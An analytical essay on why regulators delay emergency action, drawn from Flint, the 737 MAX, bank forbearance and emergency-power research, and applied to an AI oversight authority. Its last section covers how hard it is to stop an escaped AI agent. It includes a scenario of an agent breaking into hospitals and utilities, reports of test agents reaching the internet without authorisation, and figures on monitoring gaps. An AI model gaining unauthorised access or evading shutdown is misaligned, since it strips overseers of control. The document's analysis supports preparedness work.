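In Flint, Michigan, federal officials hesitated because they thought the case was someone else's responsibility. In April 2014, the city stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began using river water without the treatment that keeps lead pipes from corroding. Michigan's environmental department enforced federal drinking-water law in the state, under the supervision of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA could issue an emergency order itself if contamination might present "an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health and if state and local authorities had not acted to protect people.

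The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Drinking Water Contamination in Flint, Michigan, Demonstrates a Need to Clarify EPA* (2016) concludes that the agency's regional office had met both conditions for using its emergency powers by June 2015. In February, the office had received a test result of 6 parts of lead per billion, just above the level at which the city had to treat its water against corrosion. The state said the treatment was in place. In April it admitted there was none, but said none was required. By June the regional office knew of at least four homes with lead above 15 parts per billion, the level at which federal rules require utilities to act if enough samples exceed it. On 24 June, one of the region's managers described major public health concerns in an interim report.

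State officials wanted to wait for a second round of tests, expected in August, and argued that Flint had up to five years to set up the treatment. The regional office concluded that it legally could not issue an order because the state was already acting. Yet under the EPA's own guidance, in place since 1991, the agency should step in if a state's response was too slow or too weak, and could act even alongside a cooperating state.

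In September, the region briefed the enforcement office at headquarters, which recommended an emergency order. The region declined for the same reason as before. The enforcement office could issue such orders itself only in cases that spanned several regions or had national significance. The head of the EPA faced no such limit, but headquarters continued to rely on the region's view that the state was acting. The EPA issued the order on 21 January 2016, 211 days after the manager's report, when the governor and the President had both already declared an emergency.

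The region may have sincerely misread the law. The EPA had rarely issued such an order to a city in a state that ran its own programme. The great majority of its orders were in Wyoming and Indian country, where the EPA enforces the law directly, although the public data are incomplete. One explanation is that officials used the power freely when it wouldn't embarrass a state agency they had to work with. Another is that most states deal with their own emergencies, so the EPA seldom needs to step in.

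Other evidence favours the first explanation. The region kept to its reading of the law after headquarters had recommended an order, and it also neglected milder tools. Under the federal lead rule, for example, the regional administrator could in some circumstances have replaced the state's decisions on water treatment with federal ones. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Weaknesses Delayed Response to Flint Water Crisis* (2018) is mainly about the region's weak oversight. Wilson (2018), in *Management weakness delayed U.S. EPA Flint response*, summarises the finding as a focus on collaboration that kept the agency from overseeing the state effectively.

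An order in June 2015 could have required the city and state to provide safe water while they fixed the system. Residents had already been exposed for 14 months by then, and Flint returned to Detroit's water in October, so an order could have prevented only part of the harm. That part was still serious, because lead can cause developmental disorders and lower intelligence in children. The EPA and Michigan spent more than $400 million on the crisis.

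On the day of the order, the head of the EPA issued a policy that encourages staff to refer serious health threats to senior officials. One characteristic staff are told to look for is that "high and sustained public attention is possible". This gives officials a reason to act sooner in cases likely to reach the news, so a community that attracts less attention may benefit less, even if its water is just as dangerous.

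### The 737 MAX between two crashes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft model by emergency order. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had led an automatic control system to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive that required airlines to add pilot instructions to their flight manuals. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

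An FAA analysis dated 3 December 2018, which the House Transportation Committee later published, estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of roughly 45 years. On 10 March 2019, 97 days after that date, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people.

The FAA's figure of 15 crashes implied a low risk over those 97 days. It averages one crash every three years for a fleet that the FAA expected to grow to about 4,800 aircraft, but fewer than 400 were flying at the time. If risk rose in proportion to fleet size, the figure implied a roughly 1 per cent chance of another crash before 10 March. An official who trusted that estimate could reasonably have waited a few months for new software.

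The risk estimate deserved less trust than officials gave it. It assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly if the system misfired. If one crew in ten had failed, the risk would have been ten times as high. The fleet had already lost an aircraft after 17 months of commercial service, which was hard to reconcile with such a low estimate. As at Davis-Besse, the calculation that made waiting look acceptable to officials depended on an assumption that nobody had adequately tested.

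Even after the second crash, the FAA did not immediately ground the aircraft. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2023 that some FAA engineers had recommended grounding, and that one had preliminarily estimated a more than 25 per cent chance of another accident within 60 days. The estimate never went through management review because the agency lacked detailed flight data. On 12 March, the FAA said publicly that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, although China and the European Union had already acted. It grounded the aircraft the next day, citing satellite tracking data and evidence from the crash site that linked the two accidents.

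A grounding order can last just a few days, so the case for waiting for such data was weaker than if the alternative had been a permanent ban. A regulator that takes a 25 per cent risk seriously can ground the aircraft first and lift the order if the data show no connection. Foreign authorities did roughly this, though they also had less at stake, because Boeing was not their manufacturer and the FAA had been the first to certify the aircraft.

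### Food recalls that the regulator seldom has to order

A regulator may issue few orders for reasons other than reluctance. Since 2011, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to order a food recall if there is a reasonable probability that a contaminated product will cause serious illness or death. It must first give the company a chance to recall the product voluntarily. The FDA issued its first order in April 2018, after Triangle Pharmanaturals, a Las Vegas company whose products contained salmonella, refused to cooperate.

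Before then, the FDA had at least twice sent a company a formal letter offering it a last chance to recall its products. One letter, in 2013, concerned pet treats contaminated with salmonella, and another that year concerned a diet supplement linked to liver disease. Both companies recalled their products. This is fairly good evidence that the power worked without the FDA having to issue an order, since each company did what was asked after receiving a dated letter.

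The hundreds of other food recalls each year are much weaker evidence. Before 2011, the FDA could not compel most companies to recall contaminated food, but companies still did so because they feared lawsuits and wanted to keep their customers. The reserve power also didn't make every company act promptly. In 2017, the health department's inspector general reported that in the 30 recalls it examined, companies had taken an average of 57 days to begin after the FDA learned of the hazard. The auditors had chosen these recalls deliberately, so the average for all recalls may be lower.

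A food company that receives the FDA's letter knows which product it must recall and what will happen if it refuses, but a mine operator who received MSHA's warning before 2010 could see that MSHA had never imposed the sanction on any mine.

### Why inquiries see only some decisions

Inquiries usually begin after something has gone wrong, which can make a regulator appear to have failed even when it made no mistakes. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 warnings, each with a 1 per cent chance of leading to a disaster, and that stopping the activity would in every case do more damage than it prevented. The regulator is right not to intervene, but about ten disasters follow anyway. In each, investigators find a warning that an official did not act on. They do not examine the roughly 990 warnings that no disaster followed.

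Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The EPA Office of Inspector General acknowledges its own hindsight when it concludes that intervention in Flint came late "given what we know about the consequences". In June 2015, EPA's regional office had one system test slightly above a threshold and four bad readings from homes, in a city with nearly 100,000 people on its water system. The case for an order was weaker than it looks now, but it was still strong because the missing treatment meant that the contamination would probably get worse.

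The mine audit is least affected by this problem. An explosion prompted it, but the auditors examined all 89 mines that the program had flagged, most of which had no disaster. Their finding that MSHA never enforced a notice therefore doesn't depend on Upper Big Branch. Davis-Besse, by contrast, was a single decision, and NRC officials told GAO that they make about 1,500 licensing decisions a year by the same process. A random sample of those decisions would reveal more about the agency's usual practice than one notorious case does.

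A reason for not acting can also be judged without knowing what happened next. MSHA's cap on mines per field office would have been a bad reason even if no mine had exploded. The same is true of the EPA region's reading of the law, which contradicted the agency's own guidance, and of the NRC's failure to record why it accepted a risk above its usual limit. The FAA's decision to let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash is harder to judge, because it rested on a written estimate and an interim safety measure. Its main fault was overconfidence in how pilots would respond.

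Needless interventions seldom lead to inquiries of this kind. A company can sue over one, but the court will mostly consider whether the order was lawful, not whether the danger was real. Inquiries therefore mostly recommend that regulators intervene more readily. After Flint, for example, the inspector general told the EPA to train its staff to use emergency orders and to give them checklists for when to consider one. This was sensible advice for an agency that had waited too long, but nobody had examined whether any of its earlier emergency orders had been unnecessary.

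## Statistical studies and experiments on delay and stigma

Researchers who study every large bank in a country, or every warning letter an agency sends, also see the cases in which nothing went wrong. Inquiries into disasters mostly miss these cases. The researchers can estimate how much officials delay and under what conditions, though their data rarely show why a particular official waited. Most of this research is about banks, because banks publish accounts and their failures are numerous and clearly dated.

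### Bank closures around elections

An insolvent bank can stay open by using new deposits to pay its old debts, so it often fails only when the government decides to close it or take it over. In *The Politics of Bank Failures* (2005), the economists Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç studied the ten largest commercial banks in each of 21 emerging-market countries from 1994 to 2000. They found that governments were more likely to take over or close failing banks shortly after an election than shortly before one.

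In *Too Many to Fail?*, a later study of the same banks, Brown and Dinç found that governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks in the sample. These 40 banks had been losing an average of 1.9 per cent of their assets a year before governments intervened. Unless most of the losses came in the final year, the banks must have been losing money for several years by then.

The sample covers only takeovers and closures. Governments often hide milder help, such as emergency loans, because news of it could start a run on the bank. A government that quietly supported a bank until after the election therefore looks inactive in the data.

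The pattern also appears outside emerging markets. *Elections, political competition and bank failure* (Liu and Ngo, 2013) found that US banks were about 45 per cent less likely to fail in the year before an election for state governor. States fix the dates of these elections in advance, so the health of the banks can't have influenced the timing.

Del Angel and Richardson (2022), in *Independent Regulators and Financial Stability*, have the best evidence that delay by regulators, and not just economic stimulus by governors, keeps weak banks open before elections. They studied a reform in the early twentieth century that put previously independent bank regulators under the supervision of state governors. After the reform, fewer of the banks under the governors' control failed during campaigns for governor. Failures did not fall among nationally chartered banks, which the governors did not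 control, although a stronger economy would have helped them too. Nor did failures fall during campaigns for other offices.

Delay also had some immediate benefits. In the same study, fewer businesses went bankrupt when regulators closed fewer banks during campaigns. A governor who put off a closure may therefore have been protecting local employers as well as trying to keep votes, even if the eventual cost was higher.

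When a German savings bank is in distress, either a county-level politician or a state-level association can deal with it. Bian, Haselmann and colleagues (2020) found in *The Political Economy of Decentralization* that the local politician was 30 per cent less likely to arrange a bailout in the year before an election, although distress was no more or less common then. Closing a bank and bailing it out are opposite measures, but voters may dislike both, and a politician with an association to turn to can leave the unpopular decision to someone else.

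Elections do not always make governments slower to intervene. Liu and Ngo found that the fall in bank failures before elections doubled where the governor's party controlled both houses of the state legislature, and that a lack of political competition could explain the whole average effect. Keefer (2007) compared countries in *Elections, Special Interests, and Financial Crisis* and found that competitively elected governments intervened faster in insolvent banks during a crisis and gave them less public money, by 10 to 20 per cent of GDP. A plausible explanation is that a strong opposition has the means and motive to expose a delay. An AI authority that answers to one dominant party might therefore find it easier to put off an unpopular order than one that answers to a divided legislature.

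### When many banks are weak

In *Too Many to Fail?*, Brown and Dinç asked whether a government's treatment of one bank depends on the health of the others. In theory, when many banks are weak, a government might act quickly to stop the trouble spreading, or it might hold back because it can't deal with them all at once.

The study used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a bank fails at a given moment if it has survived until then. The model also has to account for banks that another bank buys, since nobody can know whether those would have failed. Other banks bought 32 of the private banks in the sample. A weak bank may be more likely to look for a buyer, but a simpler model would treat these sales as unrelated to the bank's health.

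Brown and Dinç found that governments were less likely to take over or close a bank when the country's other banks were weak. When the health of those other banks improved from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the chance of a takeover or closure rose by about 15 to 40 per cent. The result held after they allowed for the state of the economy, financial crises and the size of the bank. The effect was stronger for larger banks and for governments with large budget deficits.

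The link with deficits suggests that money is part of the reason for delay. In 34 of the 40 cases the government took over the bank and kept running it, which is expensive. Suspending an AI model costs the treasury little, so this reason may not apply. But if researchers found the same dangerous fault in every leading developer's models, an authority that would suspend one developer's models might still be unwilling to suspend them all, even though the danger would be greater.

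### Press criticism and the drug regulator

The bank studies show politicians influencing regulators but provide little evidence on how regulators protect their own reputations. *The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement* (Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2013) measured how long two of the FDA's drug-enforcement divisions took to decide on warning letters, and compared these times with press coverage of how well the agency was protecting consumers.

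The FDA decided faster when press coverage was critical and more slowly when it was favourable, but only in periods when the agency was getting a lot of press attention. Almost all the criticism was that the two divisions enforced too little.

This last finding doesn't fit easily with the theory that officials mostly expect blame for acting. The blame reported in newspapers was for the FDA's failure to act, and it made officials act faster. Companies may complain about excessive enforcement in private or in court, where a study of the press would miss their complaints. The result is still consistent with the earlier account of how officials weigh blame, because the balance between the two kinds of complaint determines whether they speed up or slow down. An AI authority whose press coverage was mostly about lost services and damaged companies might react to criticism by slowing down.

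The study has two main limits. First, officials may find it much easier to hurry a warning letter than an order to stop selling a drug, because the letter only threatens action. Second, the study measures how quickly officials acted, not whether they acted correctly. Officials under attack may have dealt with real dangers sooner, or sent letters that more careful work would have shown to be unnecessary.

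The same concern with reputation affects approvals. *Regulatory Balancing Acts* examined the FDA's approvals of medical devices from 2002 to 2021 and found that lobbying was associated with faster approval on average, but that this association could reverse after product recalls. The study suggests that officials normally take contact with a company as a sign that it has dealt with the foreseeable risks, but trust it less after a recall shows that their confidence was misplaced. If officials who oversee AI behave the same way, a developer's good relations with them might protect it from an order until its first serious incident and then count against it.

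### A rule that forces regulators to act

In the 1980s hundreds of American savings institutions failed, and critics blamed regulators for using their discretion to wait. In 1991 Congress responded with a rule called prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what would be left for a bank's owners if it sold its assets and paid its debts, so it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do.

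Regulators sort banks into five categories using several ratios of capital to assets. The two risk-based ratios weight assets by their riskiness, while the leverage ratio uses unweighted total assets. Tier 1 capital is the most reliable kind, mainly shareholders' equity. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) sets out the thresholds that applied during the 2008 crisis.

| Category | Total risk-based capital | Tier 1 risk-based capital | Leverage ratio |
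|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

A bank must pass all three tests to count as adequately capitalised. For example, a bank with 9 per cent total capital and 6 per cent Tier 1 capital is still undercapitalised if its leverage ratio is 3.5 per cent. An undercapitalised bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital. Regulators must generally close a critically undercapitalised bank within 90 days.

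*Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, examined a sample of 111 of the 489 banks that were undercapitalised at some time between January 2006 and March 2010. It concluded that regulators generally took the steps the rule required, and that this limited forbearance towards failing banks. An earlier GAO audit (2007) had reached a similar conclusion, but it covered years when few banks were in trouble.

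Some officials welcomed being required to act. Regulators told GAO that the rule helped state authorities close banks "in the face of significant pressure to forbear". This fits the earlier suggestion that officials may prefer a requirement to act over having to decide for themselves.

The 1991 law also gave regulators a more discretionary power. Under section 39, they "may" demand a plan to correct weaknesses other than low capital, such as bad management or risky lending. They rarely did so. The main exception was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which required plans from 21 institutions. The contrast with the capital rule is notable because the same agencies held both powers over the same banks. But it does not prove that discretion leads to inaction, because regulators said they had other tools that were more flexible and equally effective. In the inspectors general's sample,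 86 per cent of the undercapitalised banks were under a formal enforcement action.

### Why the trigger came too late

Following the rule did not save most of the banks. GAO counted 569 banks that became undercapitalised between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed, 223 were still in difficulty, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund, and only 30 were open and no longer in difficulty.

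All 270 failures cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets, only slightly below the 29.1 per cent at the 25 banks that failed without ever being classed as undercapitalised. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the rule had reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

GAO's figures probably understate what the rule achieved, because they compare only banks that failed. They leave out any bank that survived because it raised new capital to avoid the rule, so they are little help in estimating how many failures the rule prevented. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to avoid the rule.

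The rule's main weakness was that it relied on capital, which can look healthy after a bank's loans have gone bad because the bank may not record the full loss until months after a borrower stops paying. At the start of 2008, troubled loans and repossessed property made up about 4.5 per cent of assets at the banks that would later fail, compared with 1.25 per cent at healthy ones. Nearly half the banks that failed after triggering the rule had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less.

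Regulators often knew a bank was in danger long before it failed. GAO reviewed 252 banks that failed between 2008 and September 2010 and found that regulators had put 82.5 per cent of them on a watch list in the two years before they failed. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But GAO found that in many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only days before the bank became undercapitalised or failed.

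The inspectors general reached a more favourable conclusion than GAO, finding that regulators had usually taken formal action before a bank became undercapitalised. The two audits used different evidence. GAO considered the agencies' enforcement records too unreliable to use alone, so it also used reviews of individual failures and eight case studies. The inspectors general did find, however, that regulators typically acted only after a bank's finances had begun to decline, and that they struggled to restrain risky lending while it was still profitable. A regulator may find it just as hard to restrain an AI model that is popular and making money.

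An earlier trigger would have applied to more of the failing banks, but also to many that survived. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and banks rated 4 or 5 are "problem banks". According to the inspectors general, 679 institutions were problem banks between January 2006 and March 2010 but never became undercapitalised. If the law had required regulators to intervene at a rating of 4, they would have had to act against all of these. Some may have recovered because regulators had already pressed them to change, and others may never have been in serious danger, so the totals don't show how many of the interventions would have been false alarms.

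*Supervising failing banks* (2026), a presentation of new research, describes a heated debate in which some critics accuse bank supervisors of forbearance and others accuse them of restricting credit too much. An intervention trigger set low enough to satisfy the first group would give the second group stronger grounds for objecting.

GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers based on specific unsafe practices, and 23 of the 29 experts it surveyed agreed that the rule needed changing. In 2013 the regulators raised the capital thresholds. By June 2015, according to GAO, they were still considering other triggers and had added none. Capital is a late sign of trouble, but regulators and banks agree on how to calculate it. They would find it harder to agree on when a bank's management is bad enough to require intervention.

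### What banks paid to avoid the discount window

The best-known measurement of stigma in a crisis concerns banks that borrow from the US Federal Reserve. The discount window, through which the Federal Reserve lends to banks against collateral, carries the stigma mentioned earlier. In December 2007, the Federal Reserve began to auction loans to the same banks against the same collateral. A bank that borrowed at an auction attracted less suspicion because many others borrowed alongside it.

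Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues (2015), in *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis*, used the auctions to measure the stigma. A bank that bid a higher interest rate at auction than the discount window charged must have valued avoiding the window. They found that banks were willing to pay about 0.44 percentage points more in annual interest to avoid it, rising to 1.26 points after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, when banks most needed the help. On a 28-day loan of $1 billion, that is about $340,000 extra at first and almost $1 million after the collapse.

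In *Can Discount Window Stigma Be Cured?*, Armantier and Holt used a laboratory experiment to test remedies that a central bank can't easily try in a crisis. They found that stigma is difficult to remove once it has attached to a facility. People in a laboratory play for small sums and have no careers to protect, so the experiment is better evidence about how stigma works than about its size in practice. It suggests that routine emergency orders would reduce stigma more if an authority issued them from the start.

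These findings concern stigma for the borrower, the bank that decides whether to use the discount window and suffers if others find out. The authority decides whether to issue an emergency order against an AI developer, and nobody has measured what officials would give up to avoid the embarrassment of issuing one. The banking figures bear more directly on developers than on officials. If banks pay extra to avoid a loan that might make them look weak, a developer may also go to some expense to avoid a public suspension. It might withdraw a faulty model early, which would be useful, or it might delay telling the authority about the fault.

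### Constitutions and states of emergency

The research so far mostly concerns officials who act too late, but Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have studied declarations of a state of emergency, a power that governments can easily abuse. Most constitutions have rules for these declarations, but the rules differ on who may declare an emergency, who must approve it, and what extra powers the government gains.

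In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2018), Bjørnskov and Voigt compared countries and found that governments were more likely to declare an emergency where the constitution made it politically easy to do so. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), they found that the more power a constitution gave the government in an emergency, the more people died in natural disasters of similar severity. They had expected these powers to save lives. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. They also found that human rights suffered more where emergencies were easier to declare.

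Countries with strong emergency powers in their constitutions may differ in other ways that affect how they cope with disasters, such as the quality of their civil service, so the link between these powers and deaths may not be causal. A state of emergency can also suspend the rights of a whole population, whereas an order under the FRONTIER Act would restrict one company's work on its models. The finding about declarations is more likely to apply to AI, because it concerns how officials respond when a power is easier or harder to use. A law that makes emergency orders against AI developers easier to issue will probably lead to more of them, including some that are unnecessary or political.

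### What carries over to AI developers

In all these fields, the timing of official action depends partly on things other than the danger. Governments close banks later when an election is near or other banks are weak, and the FDA sends letters faster when the press attacks it. The design of the rules also affects whether officials act. Regulators used the mandatory capital rule far more consistently than their discretionary power under section 39, and governments declare more emergencies where it is easy to do so.

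The size of these effects doesn't carry over to AI. Brown and Dinç could estimate the effect of weak banks because they had 164 banks and 40 failures to compare. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and the public record contains one American emergency order against them. Even if officials delayed every order until after an election, researchers would need many years of cases to distinguish the pattern from chance, so outsiders will have to judge an AI authority mainly from its documents.

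The other obstacle is that AI has no equivalent of bank capital. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes borrowing from bank regulation but acknowledges where the comparison fails. An auditor can check a bank's capital against its accounts, but no such accounts exist for what a model can do. Markets also constantly reprice the risk of lending to a bank, and there is no comparable price for a developer's safety.

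Mehta suggests several substitutes. One multiplies the computing used to train a model by two scores between 0 and 1, the first for how independently the model can act and the second for how many people and systems it can affect. If one assessor scores a model at 0.5 and 0.4 and another scores it at 0.8 for both, the second result is more than three times the first. Bankers and regulators also disagree about capital, but seldom by that much. Mehta describes the substitutes as estimates that need testing and warns that they could give false assurance.

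AI also changes faster than banks do. Bank regulators often had more than a year's warning of a failure and still acted late. Mehta expects AI capabilities to advance in cycles of weeks to a few quarters. If a measure of AI risk lagged behind the danger as much as bank capital does, it might not trigger intervention until the developer had replaced the model.

Finally, a delay that would be tolerable in bank supervision could do far more harm with an AI system. When regulators close a bank too late, the insurance fund loses more money, but it can recover over time, as the FDIC's did after 2009. In a banking panic, a central bank can also lend heavily to stop the damage spreading. Mehta points out that no authority would have a comparable tool if a dangerous model had already copied itself widely.

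## Whether an order to stop a model or its computing could be carried out

An official who thinks a model is dangerous may still hold back because an order might not stop it. The earlier examples assumed that a suspension would avert 80 per cent of the harm. If it would avert only 40 per cent, the probability of disaster that justifies a suspension doubles from 2.5 to 5 per cent. For an official in ordinary times who cares only about blame, the threshold rises from 40 to 80 per cent. If the suspension would avert less than 32 per cent of the harm, that official would never order it, however likely the disaster. The formula also leaves out the blame that an order would bring if it visibly failed.

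### Hosted models, training runs and released weights

Whether an order would work depends mainly on who controls the computers. A developer can quickly withdraw a model hosted on servers it controls, as Anthropic did in June. Stopping a model would be much harder for an authority that had to close the buildings housing the computers. As Axios points out, a powerful system runs on many computers at once, so it can't be shut off at a single point. Running a model also takes far less computing than training it. In the Brown University white paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) therefore expect the sites that could run a dangerous system to be smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it.

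A developer can also halt its own training run. During its August pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But if a developer disobeyed an order to stop training, customers would not notice. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, says no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

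To stop a model with published weights, the authority would have to find everyone running a copy and order them to stop. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that users can modify open models with little oversight, so the authority might not learn of the danger. Some developers also license weights privately to businesses. These developers know who has the copies but may be unable to switch them off.

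### Six steps, with the power grid last

Colgan and colleagues arrange the ways of stopping an out-of-control AI system as a ladder.

| Step | Who acts | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer or the business using the system | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect the system from the network or revoke its credentials voluntarily | The developer or cloud provider | Nobody has a complete list of the credentials |
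| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers it doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses or nobody can reach it, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre's landlord | Many private parties must act, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
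| 6. Disconnect the facility from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the system uses computers abroad |

They make cutting grid power the last step because it is the least precise and most disruptive. Suppose a dangerous agent uses 2 per cent of the computing in a shared data centre. Switching off its servers would stop only the agent, but cutting the building's power would also stop the other 98 per cent, some of which may belong to hospitals or banks.

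Officials would need the later steps if the developer was unwilling or unable to act, if its own controls were compromised, or if people couldn't agree quickly enough that they had lost control. A capable system might also resist being stopped. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to systems that couldn't quickly restart elsewhere.

Their main example is an agent that a mid-sized firm has built from a licensed frontier model and runs on rented computers in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. The company that trained the original model can't stop the agent, because the licence gives it no control over the firm's version or the computers. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to keep the ability to shut systems down, might not help either, because its revenue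 threshold probably excludes the firm that could shut down the agent. Colgan and colleagues similarly criticise current proposals in general for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it.

### Why officials could not quickly cut the power

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut power to an escaped AI system fast enough. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial facility in an emergency, and that their drafters didn't imagine a building whose computers could endanger people thousands of miles away.

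Officials would first have to find the building where the AI agent is running, which is difficult if the agent rents computing from several companies. Then they would need someone with authority to order the building's power disconnected. The utility, the grid operator and the government all have a role in this, and a utility without a clear legal duty to disconnect a paying customer has good reason to refuse. If the companies involved don't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, and a court order may come too late.

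Even a successful disconnection might leave the computers running. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept operating with on-site backup power. An operator willing to turn off its generators could simply turn off the servers, so disconnection is least effective against an operator who refuses to cooperate. It would still limit how long the facility could run if officials also stopped fuel deliveries.

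The legal finding is less conclusive than the practical one. Colgan and colleagues recognise that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. A utility might also obey a legally doubtful instruction, as Anthropic did in June. The lack of clear authority matters most in the intermediate cases that Colgan and colleagues emphasise, where the danger is serious but officials could still expect to have to defend in court any action they took without a legal basis.

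### A pause on training above a computing threshold

Some researchers would prefer to stop dangerous models before their training is finished. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system for halting training runs that exceed a set amount of computing. It would combine limits built into chips, a registry of chips and their buyers, and legal controls on chip production and export. One of the researchers behind the proposal belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for such a pause.

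Regulatory proposals often include closer scrutiny of training runs above 10²⁵ operations, or of groups of chips that can perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a group would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours and the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ in under 12 days. Real training is slower because chips spend much of the time waiting for data. But an authority that relied on monthly reports could still learn of a run only after it had ended, which is a good argument for limits that work automatically.

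The threshold would need frequent revision, because better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed fell by half every year, after three years a fixed limit would permit a model that would originally have required eight times the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel adjust the threshold using broad tests of what models can do. They reject using such tests as the trigger, because a test can miss a danger nobody thought to look for.

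A computing threshold is also a crude measure of danger, because it would stop every run above the limit, including harmless ones, and do nothing about models already in use. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, claims that a cap would leave 99 per cent of AI development unaffected. But the share of projects affected is a poor measure of the disruption, since the few largest runs produce the models that most customers use.

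The same machinery could suspend one developer's computing. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that need a valid authorisation to run, according to Axios. If each authorisation expired after a month, an official who hesitated to order a shutdown could stop a model by not renewing it. A hostile official could stop a company's work the same way, leaving no order for anyone to challenge. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need to be harder to bypass. Al Ramiah and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their hardware measures aren't ready and that governments may lack the will to adopt the scheme.

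### OpenAI's shutdown procedures

For now, an authority would depend on developers' own controls. After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress asked OpenAI about its safeguards, and it replied in a letter dated 31 August 2026. The company said its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). It also said it would monitor more closely which tools its systems use and had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests.

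People at OpenAI still decide whether to pause activity. Automated alerts go to researchers and security engineers, who pause the flagged activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully autonomous shutdown.

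The 30-minute rule addresses a failure that better switches alone would not have fixed. In his reply to OpenAI, Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote that the company's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the tests had continued both times. The company could have stopped them. Under the new rule, staff who can't decide whether an alert is genuine must pause the activity. This suits internal tests, where a false alarm disrupts little. If staff applied the rule to a model that millions of people use, it could cause frequent and expensive interruptions.

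OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But Casar complained that the company had not released the logs or disclosed how many times its models had gained unauthorised internet access during training or testing. Anthropic's monitoring has gaps too. Axios reports that the company tested it ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It missed 20 of the attacks in all ten tests and caught only eight in all ten.

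Automated shutdown would be faster than an order from any official. But as long as the developer decides what counts as severe, an authority that distrusts the developer's judgement will need its own power to order a stop.

### Plans for an emergency

Officials will lose time in an emergency if they first have to work out who should act and on what evidence. In a preparedness study for the research institute RAND, Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without one, each official can reasonably wait for someone else to declare the emergency. Governments and developers also disagreed about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control and what the warning signs would be. The researchers recommend that developers agree in advance when and to whom to escalate a warning, rehearse the procedure, and prepare ways to contain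 a system quickly. They also suggest that governments track computing and consider requiring developers to report incidents.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) proposes that the US government prepare for AI emergencies, including a loss of control, as it does for terrorism and pandemics. The Future Society says there is still no federal plan for what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. An emergency order could help only with the first kind. For the second, he recommends investing beforehand in systems that a rogue AI couldn't easily attack.

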